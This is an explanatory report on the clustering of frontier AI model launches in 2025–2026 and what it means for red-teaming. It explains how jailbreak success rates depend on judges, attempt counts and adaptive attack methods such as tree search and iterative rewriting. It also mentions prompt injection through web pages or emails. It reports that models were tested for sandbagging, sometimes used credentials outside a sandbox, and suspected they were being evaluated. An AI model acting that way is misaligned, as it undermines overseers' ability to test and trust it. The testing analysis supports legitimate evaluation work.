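# Why frontier AI labs release flagship models close together, and what this means for adversarial testing

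## What exactly is released, and what does an adversarial test measure?

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each launched a flagship model (the main general-purpose model in a developer's range) within ten days of each other. According to a table on the technology blog TecAdmin (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

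All three are large language models, programs that generate text, code and commands for other software one small piece at a time. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as help with malware or fraud. Adversarial evaluation, or red-teaming, is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to get past those refusals, and a jailbreak is an input that succeeds. Developers red-team their own models before launch; outside researchers, and the security teams of companies that buy access, may do so before or after. A run of launches gives these testers several new systems to test in the same two weeks, while existing results on older systems may or may not still hold. To judge whether an old result still holds, one has to know exactly what system the testers had and what they counted.

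### From training run to retirement

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous corpus. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but no reliable tendency to refuse anything. In post-training, the developer trains the same weights further, typically on example answers and ratings of answers, which produces most of the refusal behaviour. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) divide a model's life into eight stages, from data collection to deployment and maintenance, and place changes in refusal and instruction-following at post-training. They also note that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can weaken refusals. A customer who fine-tunes a model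 therefore has a version that the provider never red-teamed.

During post-training, the developer saves fixed versions of the model, called snapshots, tests some of them, trains further, and eventually picks one to release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's capabilities, risks and tests, lists "iterative model evaluations" under the release decision. To check for sandbagging, where a model hides abilities during a test, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A figure in a system card can therefore describe several versions combined, including some that customers never used.

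Outside testers usually arrive late in this process, and the version they test may differ from the one released. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities) all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release. But METR had an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", according to an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR wanted to put limits on what the model can do, so testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution. The same reasoning doesn't apply to refusals, because training that reduces one skill could leave them unchanged, strengthen them or weaken them, and nobody can tell which without testing the final snapshot.

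Only some pre-launch tests are adversarial, and percentages from different kinds of tests are easy to confuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, *System Card* (2026), covers several kinds of "pre-deployment evaluations". Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, a sister product of Fable 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, which measures capability. It also reports that the model used files or credentials outside its permitted area in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, inside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. This measures how often the model breaks out unprompted when that is usually the only way to finish a task. Neither test involved an attacker or measured how hard the model is to jailbreak.

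A launch can stretch over weeks. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity companies in late October, as reported in Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November. People outside Google had therefore been using the model for a week or more before 10 November, the date that goes into the tables.

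A model's behaviour can change again after launch. The developer may issue a point release (a small numbered update, such as 5 to 5.1), redirect an existing model name to a newer snapshot, or adjust the filters around the model without changing its weights. For example, in its June 2026 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic described the safeguards on Fable 5 as deliberately conservative, triggering in under 5% of sessions on average, and said it was working to reduce false alarms as fast as it could. Those filter changes could soon have made a red-team result from launch week out of date.

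The last change is the model's retirement. TecAdmin lists 11 December 2026 as the date OpenAI shuts down GPT-5, and 9 November 2027 as the earliest shutdown date for Fable 5.2. Customers then have to switch their software to another model, and the old test results do not apply to the new model.

### The model and the product

A deployed product normally combines the model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search or code execution, and account monitoring. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also count stored memories, retrieved documents and the human operators as part of the system.

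Anthropic's November release shows the difference unusually clearly because the company sells one set of weights as two products, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, where those safeguards are looser. A request for a working exploit might therefore fail against Fable and succeed against Mythos, even though the weights are the same.

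When Fable's classifiers (small programs that sort requests by risk) block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a reply from Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Help Net Security. For blocked biology requests, it serves one from Claude Opus 5. A tester who sends a cybersecurity request to "Fable 5.2" may therefore be grading Opus 4.8. A harmful answer from Opus 4.8 is still a failure of the product, but it isn't evidence about Fable's own weights.

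Labs also update their filters on a separate schedule. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The company says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, and it may well be right. But a more precise filter or a laxer one could explain the drop equally well, and telling which requires an adversarial test of both versions.

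Monitoring is harder to test. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 check for patterns of misuse across many requests, so a patient attacker might lose the account before succeeding. A test that scores each reply separately doesn't measure that protection.

Tools, by contrast, increase the harm a jailbreak can do. A jailbroken agent with access to a company's database can change the records as well as produce bad text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string of characters can be harmless in a chatbot and dangerous in an agent with that access. Tools also open a route of attack that a bare model lacks, since an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email that the agent later reads.

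### What an attack success rate counts

An adversarial evaluation needs a target, meaning a particular snapshot in a particular product configuration, and a set of harmful requests to try on it. It needs an attacker, human or automated, who turns each request into actual inputs, and a limit on how many tries the attacker gets. Finally it needs a judge, again human or automated, who decides whether a reply really gave the forbidden help. The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR:

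ASR = confirmed successful attacks ÷ attempts × 100%

In an invented example, a security team sends 200 harmful requests to a model, one try each, and its judge confirms 6 successes. The ASR is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. If the team instead allows ten tries per request and 24 of the 200 requests eventually succeed, the ASR is 12% when each request counts as one attempt. It is 1.2% when all 2,000 tries count and each of the 24 requests succeeded once. In the original test, a stricter judge who rejects 2 of the 6 successes would lower the ASR to 2%. If the model had returned nothing to 50 of the requests and the team excluded them, the ASR would be 6 ÷ 150, or 4%. The model's weights are the same in every case, so "this model has an ASR of 3%" describes the whole test, including the number of tries, the judge and the counting rules.

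The results of real evaluations shift by at least as much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and two other Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An automated scorer flagged likely successes during each attack. Five judge models, each from a different vendor, then graded the flagged replies, and Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four agreed.

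The ASR depends heavily on the choice of four votes out of five as the threshold. Across the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models, Opus 4.8's pooled ASR is 5.76% at that threshold, but it would be 10.39% if one vote were enough and 1.37% if all five judges had to agree. The replies are the same in each case, so the threshold alone changes the figure more than sevenfold. The judges also differ widely in how often they rate a reply as harmful. Across all 6,840 replies that the panel graded, the rate was 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

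A single lenient judge can distort the measured rate even more. In one of the attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that the in-attack scorer had flagged. Franco reports an ASR of 7.66%, based on 333 confirmed cases in 4,346 attempts. Counting every flagged reply would have given roughly 49%. The published rates could also be too low, because the panel never saw replies that the scorer hadn't flagged, so Franco treats them as lower bounds.

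Judges also have to read the whole response. Franco manually reviewed a random sample of confirmed cases and found that around a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, but most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A judge who read only the first lines would mark those responses as safe.

The number also depends on the mix of requests. Under the strongest attack, Opus 4.8 complied with 18.6% of child-safety requests and 3.3% of intellectual-property requests, so a set with more of one and less of the other would yield a different total. The result depends on the attacker too. Franco switched to a newer attacker model between two rounds of testing, and notes that comparisons across the rounds are therefore between pairs of target and attacker.

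Franco tested the models through a hosted API and did not simulate production system prompts, output filters or account monitoring. Franco expects those layers to lower the real-world success of attacks further. That seems right for an ordinary chat product, but it is less obvious for an agent with tools, where the surrounding software adds ways to attack as well as barriers.

Test results may also differ from behaviour in real use because a model may recognise that it is being tested, and better record-keeping will not fix this. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a low ASR partly reflects that detection.

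### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

Attack methods divide roughly by whether the attacker reads the replies. With a fixed prompt set, the tester writes the inputs beforehand, or generates them mechanically by, for example, encoding the request or wrapping it in a standard role-play, and sends them regardless of how the model replies. An adaptive attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. The attacker is now often another language model. Franco used uncensored open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) as attackers so that they would not refuse to take part.

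Franco ran four kinds of attack on Opus 4.8. Tree search, known as TAP, grows several candidate prompts at once, scores the replies and drops the weak branches. PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. PAP rewords the request once, using ordinary persuasion, and does not adapt to the reply. H4RM3L applies six fixed templates.

| Attack on Opus 4.8 | Uses the target's replies? | Confirmed / attempts | ASR |
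|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 667 / 7,826 | 8.52% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR), 38 of 55 subcategories | Yes | 333 / 4,346 | 7.66% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | No | 235 / 7,826 | 3.00% |
| Fixed templates (H4RM3L) | No | 80 / 46,956 | 0.17% |

Tree search's success rate per attempt is fifty times that of fixed templates, partly because the two methods count attempts differently. One tree-search attempt is a whole search with many prompts, while each of the six templates counts as a separate attempt. The templates succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1%, so tree search's success rate per request is still at least eight times as high. A team that tested Opus 4.8 with templates alone would have greatly overestimated how well it resists attacks.

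Most of the adaptive attackers' successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further rounds added little. No human expert took part, so these rates don't measure how often a skilled and determined person could succeed.

Fixed sets still have one advantage, because a tester can send the same inputs to two versions of a model and compare the answers line by line. An adaptive attacker writes new prompts on every run, partly at random and partly in response to the target, so two runs against the same snapshot usually give different ASRs.

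## Are the launches closer together than chance would make them?

Since August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have repeatedly launched major models within days or weeks of one another, including in November 2026. The labs may well watch each other's schedules, but each now releases a major model roughly once a month, so their launches would often fall close together by chance. At that pace, three labs that ignored each other completely would still all launch within a ten-day window about twice a year.

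### The clusters since August 2025

| Cluster | Launches | Days from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August), GPT-5 (7 August), Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | 6 for Google and OpenAI |
| November to December 2025 | Gemini 3 (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (by 25 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 23 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (both 5 February) | 0 |
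| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early April, restricted), GPT-5.5 (April) | Uncertain, up to four weeks |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th), Gemini 4 Carbon (10th), GPT-6.2 Astra (17th), Gemini 4 Neon (18th) | 9 |

The dates for November 2026 are the firmest. TecAdmin took them from the vendors' own pages. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* also dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, and the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) cites official posts of 10, 17 and 18 November for the other three models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Fable 5.1 as generally available on 1 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered OpenAI's release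 two days later.

The earlier dates come from press reports, some of which give only a month. Google opened Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August 2025 (Johnivan, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date*), and GPT-5 came out on 7 August, according to 9to5Mac. Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025) places the release of Opus 4.1 in August but doesn't give the day.

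The cluster at the end of 2025 is much looser. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, after an internal alert about Google's progress (Malay Mail, 2025, *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google*). OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 in November, and if that model is counted instead of GPT-5.2, all three labs launched that month.

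April 2026 barely qualifies as a cluster of flagship launches. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a strictly limited release early in the month, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, places GPT-5.5 in April but doesn't give a day.

Only November 2026, and perhaps August 2025, brought launches from all three labs inside ten days. The February and September clusters are pairs.

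### How often the labs release

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists the release dates of 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, from GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to the last release on 16 July 2026. It leaves out image, video and embedding models, and counts a family of models launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between one release and the next from any of these labs was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

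Segreto points out that the eight-day gap between flagship releases is "largely a composition effect". Release rates add up, so the combined gap has to be shorter than any single lab's, even if no lab reacts to the others. In 2026 OpenAI released a flagship every 35 days on average and Anthropic every 29, which together makes one about every 16 days. Five more labs that each averaged one every 81 days would bring the combined gap down to 8.

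However, the number of labs explains the size of the gap between releases better than it explains why the gap has shrunk since 2024. OpenAI's average gap fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and then 35, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29. Those figures imply that the two companies made a little over half of all the counted releases in each of the three periods. If new entrants had driven the fall, that share should have shrunk. The gap shrank mostly because existing labs began releasing more often. Segreto attributes part of this to labs starting to ship point releases between flagships instead of saving everything for an annual one. They can only make that change once, so the gap may not keep halving.

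### What chance alone would produce

The simplest model of chance treats releases as random arrivals, which statisticians call a Poisson process. A release is equally likely on any day, and one release makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the mean gap is *g* days, the probability that at least two more releases follow a given one within *w* days is:

P = 1 − e^(−w/g) × (1 + w/g)

The part after the minus sign is the probability of seeing no further release, or only one, in those *w* days. With a mean gap of 8 days and a ten-day window, w/g is 1.25 and P comes to about 0.36. So about 36% of all runs of three consecutive releases should fit inside ten days. Applying the formula to each of Segreto's periods gives:

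| Period | Releases | Mean gap | Chance that three in a row fit inside ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from 14 March | 8 | 38 days | 3% |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 5% |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 16% |
| 2026, to 16 July | 23 | 8 days | 36% |

Three flagship releases in ten days would have been remarkable in 2023, but in early 2026 chance alone should produce such clusters. The 23 releases of that period contain 21 overlapping runs of three, and about seven of those runs should fit inside ten days by chance.

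Segreto also reports a median gap of 7 days for 2026. If releases clustered, there would be many short gaps and a few long ones, and the median would be well below the mean. Even purely random releases with a mean gap of 8 days would have a median gap of only about 5.5 days. The median of 7 therefore suggests that releases were, if anything, more evenly spaced than random ones. This evidence is weak, because with so few gaps, luck could easily move the median by a day or two.

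The formula counts any three releases from the seven labs, even if two come from the same lab. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched, which is less likely to happen by chance. If each of these three labs releases flagships at random and independently, once every 30 days on average, the probability that a given lab launches at least once in a given ten-day window is 1 − e^(−10/30), or 28.3%. The probability that all three do so is 0.283³, or about 2.3%. A year holds 36.5 separate ten-day windows, so this should happen about 0.8 times a year.

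That figure is too low for a comparison with November, however. Fixed windows miss every cluster that straddles a boundary, and nobody who notices a cluster in the news has drawn the boundaries beforehand. November's window starts on the 9th because Anthropic launched on the 9th. If the window may start on any day, a new cluster begins whenever a lab that has been quiet for ten days launches and both of the others have launched within the past ten. The expected number per day is:

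3 × (1/30) × 0.717 × 0.283² ≈ 0.0058

This comes to about 2.1 clusters a year, or 1.9 between 1 January and 18 November 2026. For that period, the table of clusters has one three-lab case that is certain. A complete search of the year's launch dates might find another, but nothing so far suggests more clusters than chance would produce.

Three-lab clusters should have been rarer at the pace of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each averaged just over 50 days between launches that year. If Google's average was similar, chance would have produced a cluster within ten days about once every two years. August 2025 may have had one. The looser cluster in November and December spanned 23 days, and chance would have produced between one and two clusters of that length a year.

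Two labs will sometimes launch on the same day by chance. If each launches 12 times a year on random dates, the expected number of shared dates is 12 × 12 ÷ 365, or about 0.4 a year. But ten of the 12 launches with exact dates in the table fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If both labs launch only on those days, there are about 156 possible dates a year, and the expected number rises to 0.9. Three labs form three pairs, so some pair should share a date nearly three times a year. The double launch of 5 February 2026 would therefore be unsurprising even if the labs had chosen their dates independently.

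The same goes for September 2026, when OpenAI launched two days after Anthropic. Two labs that each launch 12 times a year should, by chance, launch within two days of each other about twice a year, even if their launches are spread over all seven days of the week.

Random arrivals are only a rough model of a company's schedule. A lab that has just shipped a flagship usually needs some weeks before it has another, so real launches are likely to be more regular than random arrivals. This regularity can make coincidences more common. In the extreme case, where each of the three labs launches exactly every 30 days and the three cycles start at random, a given ten-day window contains launches from all three labs 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random arrivals.

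Fixed schedules also make coincidences repeat. The three cycles have a one-in-three chance of lining up within ten days of each other. If they do, the labs' releases cluster every month, and otherwise they never cluster. Real schedules are much less rigid, but two labs with development cycles of similar length could come to release at about the same time and continue to do so for several releases. To outsiders, this would look very much like coordination.

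### What counts as a flagship, and on which date

All these estimates depend on how often a lab launches a flagship, which depends on what counts as a flagship. The next table repeats the three-lab calculation for other release rates and windows. Each figure is the expected number of clusters a year if the three labs launch at random and the window may start on any day.

| Average gap for each lab | 5-day window | 10-day window | 14-day window |
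|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 2.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 30 days | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 60 days | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A ten-day cluster is surprising if an analyst counts only big new generations, at one every 60 days, but counting smaller models and point releases as well raises the expected number of clusters to five a year. The expected number differs more than sixtyfold between opposite corners of the table.

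Published counts of releases differ about threefold, depending on which models they include. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a tracker of 223 public language models from ten labs and finds one release every 4.3 days in 2025, compared with Segreto's one every 14 days. Three consecutive releases that year had a 16% chance of falling within ten days at Segreto's rate and a 67% chance at Keenable's. Keenable generated its report automatically from web sources and warns that it may contain errors, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than the size of the difference.

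Segreto and Amar Ujala also disagree about Meta. Segreto counts no frontier language model releases from the company between Llama 4 in April 2025 and July 2026, while Amar Ujala counts seven models in 2026 up to 18 November. Some of those may have come out after Segreto's count ended, but the two probably also used different counting rules.

A much stricter rule would count only models that take first place on a capability ranking. Keenable lists 27 of these on one index. The average gap between one leader and the next, taken over five leaders at a time, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. When Google announced Carbon on 28 October 2026, the model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 59, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI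 Model* (2026). Three weeks later, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gave Neon a score of 61 and third place. If both scores come from the same version of the index, Carbon lost its lead within three weeks, sooner than the 28-day average.

If the lead changed hands at random, once every 28 days on average, three changes in a row would fall within ten days only 5% of the time. A burst of new leaders would therefore be much stronger evidence of clustering than a burst of releases.

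It can be hard to say which model is the flagship even within one company. Google describes Carbon as the model for the hardest and longest projects and places Neon below it, which makes Carbon the flagship by capability. But TecAdmin notes that in the Gemini app, Carbon is available only on the most expensive plan, while Neon replaced Argon for subscribers on the two upper plans. Neon may therefore be the flagship by number of users. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents Fable as its most capable generally available model for technical fields, but recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. If "flagship" means the model that a lab expects most customers to use, Anthropic did not launch one in November 2026.

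Earlier clusters are open to similar doubts. The August 2025 cluster depends on counting Google's Deep Think, a slower reasoning system for subscribers to its top plan, as a flagship model, and the February 2026 cluster depends on counting an OpenAI coding model as one.

The result also depends on which date counts as Carbon's launch. Its early access began on 28 October, 13 days before the general release. If the general release counts, all three labs launched within eight days. If early access counts, the span from Carbon to GPT-6.2 Astra is 20 days, and the launches no longer form a cluster. Counting Neon as a flagship restores the cluster, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then launched on 9, 17 and 18 November.

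Like Carbon, other models have more than one possible release date. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from early April 2026, and *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5, launched in June, as an update of that model for general use. An analyst could date that line of models to either month. The date can also depend on place and product. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the US, while developers in both places got access on the same day. GovAI also reports that Anthropic pulled Fable 5 because of US export controls. Anthropic later restored access, and a customer who waited for the model's return might reasonably count that date instead of the launch date.

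Each of these choices is defensible, but someone who makes them after seeing the release dates can nearly always find a combination that produces a tight cluster. Choosing the period afterwards has the same effect. Amar Ujala counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, out of 44 since the start of the year. At the year's average pace, about six would be expected in those six weeks. If releases came at random at that pace, a given six-week period would have 12 or more only about 2% of the time. That would be strong evidence of bunching only if the period had been chosen in advance.

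But those six weeks attracted attention because they were busy. The year up to 18 November contains seven or eight separate stretches of that length, and the chance that at least one would be this busy is about 12%, or higher if a stretch may begin on any day. The count also treats GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as two arrivals, although OpenAI launched them together. After these corrections, the original 2% is only weak evidence that the launches are closer together than chance would make them.

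### Sliding the calendars

A better test would drop the assumption of random arrivals and use each lab's real calendar. The idea is to keep the rhythm of every lab intact and break only the alignment between labs:

1. Before looking at the results, fix which models count, which date counts for a staged launch, how long the window is and how to treat overlapping clusters.
2. Count the clusters in the real calendar.
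3. Slide each lab's whole list of dates by a random number of days, a different number for each lab. Dates that run off the end of the period go back in at the start.
4. Count the clusters again, and repeat the sliding and counting, say, 10,000 times.
5. Work out the share of shifted calendars that have at least as many clusters as the real one.

If 3,000 of the 10,000 shifted calendars are at least as clustered as the real one, chance could easily explain the clusters, but if only 50 are, the labs' launches are closer together than we would expect if their calendars were independent.

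Sliding preserves a lab's own schedule, including bursts like Google's three Gemini 4 launches in nine days and the quiet spells between generations. Across all possible shifts, two labs with 12 launches each in a year share an average of 12 × 12 ÷ 365 dates, the same 0.4 as before, however regular or erratic their schedules are. But their schedules do affect how far a single year can stray from that average. The clockwork labs are the extreme example, with a cluster every month for some shifts and none for the rest.

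Two refinements seem worthwhile. Shifting by whole weeks keeps Tuesday launches on Tuesdays, so a shared preference for midweek isn't mistaken for coordination. Limiting each shift to a couple of months in either direction, or testing each year separately, avoids most of the distortion caused by labs releasing far more often in 2026 than in 2024. Unlimited shifts would move one lab's busy months on top of another's sparse ones, leaving too few clusters in the shifted calendars.

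The test has little power over a single year. With about two clusters expected by chance, the real calendar would need at least six for the excess to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Labs could therefore be timing launches deliberately even if the test found no excess. A lab that moves its launch by two days to answer a rival hardly changes the number of ten-day clusters, because the two launches would probably have fallen in the same window anyway. One could look for such moves by counting launches within a day or two of each other and checking whether the same lab tends to come second.

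An excess of close launches would not prove that labs coordinate, because the random shifts also break up patterns with outside causes, such as year-end holidays or an industry event that every lab wants to launch before. The test can show that the calendars are linked, but identifying the cause takes other evidence.

GovAI's dataset could supply much of the data needed. It lists 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, which GovAI compiled to study regional delays. Keenable's tracker has only 223 releases from ten labs over nearly the same years, so GovAI's list must include many small or specialised models. An analyst would have to select the flagships by a fixed rule and use one market's release dates throughout. The dataset omits xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but that doesn't matter for a question about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

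It also ends before the clusters of September and November 2026, so an analyst could settle the rules on the older data and then apply them to newer launches. Launches from December 2026 onwards would give a fairer test than the November cluster, because that cluster prompted the question.

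## Why do launches fall in the same weeks?

Chance alone could produce most of the clusters so far, but somebody at each lab still picks the date, and has reasons for it. A lab may time a launch to answer a rival or to get in ahead of one. Several labs may respond separately to the same outside event, such as a holiday or a new generation of chips. Or the labs may agree on dates with each other. Each explanation should leave a different pattern in the calendar:

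| Explanation | What the dates should look like |
|---|---|
| Reaction to rivals | One lab launches hours or days after another, or just before it, and labs change their dates late |
| Shared causes | Launches gather around an outside event or within the same few months, in no particular order |
| Agreement on dates | Labs take turns and avoid each other's weeks, or all hold back until one date |

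Labs that agreed on launch dates would mostly want to space them out, because a lab that launches alone has the week's news coverage and its customers' attention to itself. Yet people who suspect an agreement usually point to clusters of launches as evidence.

### Two launches within the hour

On the morning of 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had scheduled its launch for 10 a.m. Pacific time, according to Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models*. It reportedly moved the launch up by 15 minutes, and OpenAI followed within half an hour. IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* also says Anthropic went first, less than an hour before OpenAI.

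OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. Deep News uses almost the same words, so both accounts probably come from one article, and neither explains how its writer knew this. The reported 15-minute change is better evidence of a race, because a company has little reason to move a launch by so little except to release before someone else.

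Both companies launched more than a model that morning. OpenAI released Frontier, a platform on which businesses can build and manage AI agents, and Anthropic added teams of agents that split up large tasks. Products like these take more than a few days to build. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.3-Codex at once, while developers had to wait for access through the API, which lets their own software call the model. That suggests some haste, but OpenAI may have wanted more time before widening access because this was the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability.

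Both companies had a reason to launch that week apart from their rivalry. They had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February, and Anthropic's mocked OpenAI's plan to test advertising in ChatGPT. A company advertising to such a large audience will want its newest product on sale by then. The Super Bowl could therefore have put both launches in the same week, while the rivalry affected only the day and hour.

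### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December. OpenAI would put more people and computing power into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its advertising plans. The memo also promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations, would come out the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that week, on 11 December, and had reportedly brought the date forward in response to Google.

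Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer and business products, disputed this on launch day. She said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week, and that OpenAI had been building the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Other executives said selected customers, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red.

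That is probably right, but OpenAI could still have launched a nearly finished model sooner than planned in response to Gemini 3. Gemini 3 launched 13 days before the memo, and the "several weeks" of testing could have begun before or after that. The customers may also have had an earlier snapshot. Their testing does show that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 as an answer to Gemini 3, which would have been impossible in 23 days anyway.

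Simo also had reasons to play down any hurry. Admitting that OpenAI had rushed would have raised questions about safety on a day when a new lawsuit alleged that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide. And GPT-5.2 came less than a month after GPT-5.1, while OpenAI's average gap between flagships that year was 52 days. It seems more likely than not that OpenAI moved the release forward by days or perhaps a couple of weeks, which is compatible with nearly everything Simo said.

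### How far a rival can move a date

Before a launch, a lab has to train the model, test it, write the system card, set a price and find enough computing power to serve customers. A lab that hears of a rival's launch can change only when it takes the last few steps, because it can't shorten months of training. It can therefore move its launch date by days only if the model is nearly finished.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both launched in November 2026, were well into development before either company could have known the other's launch date. The training data for GPT-6.2 Astra ends on 18 May 2026, six months before its launch, and the data for Claude Fable 5.2 ends in June, about five months before. Prices are much easier to change. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write)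 and $40 per million tokens of output, down from $10 and $50. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, a 20% cut from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may well have been matching Anthropic.

If labs regularly timed launches in response to each other, we should see it in their launch dates. Suppose OpenAI has a finished model waiting for two weeks of every 30-day cycle and always releases it within three days of a launch by Anthropic. It would then follow almost half of Anthropic's launches within three days. A lab that launched at random times, once every 30 days on average, would follow only about 10% of them that closely (1 − e^(−3/30)).

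At one flagship every 29 days, Anthropic would have launched about 11 between January and 18 November 2026. If OpenAI had always responded when it could, it would have followed about five of those launches with its own within three days, compared with about one by chance. The known clusters include two such cases, in February and September, and chance alone would produce two or more about 28% of the time. A complete list of launches might add cases, but OpenAI doesn't seem to respond to every Anthropic launch.

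OpenAI released after Anthropic in all four clusters of 2026. It was minutes behind in February, two days behind in September and eight days behind in November. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, a week after Anthropic's latest model. If a coin toss decided the order each time, the same lab would come second in all four clusters one time in eight. The pattern is therefore weak evidence, and it depends on which models count. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, 12 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, so pairing those two launches would make Anthropic the follower.

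The order of launches also doesn't show which lab reacted to the other. On 5 February, Anthropic launched first, but it was reportedly the lab that changed its plans.

### What a week of delay costs

In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, explains why labs care about such short delays. Labs spend enormous sums to train a frontier model and earn back much of the money in the few months after release, while the model is widely available and still among the best. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves the lab less time to earn back what it spent.

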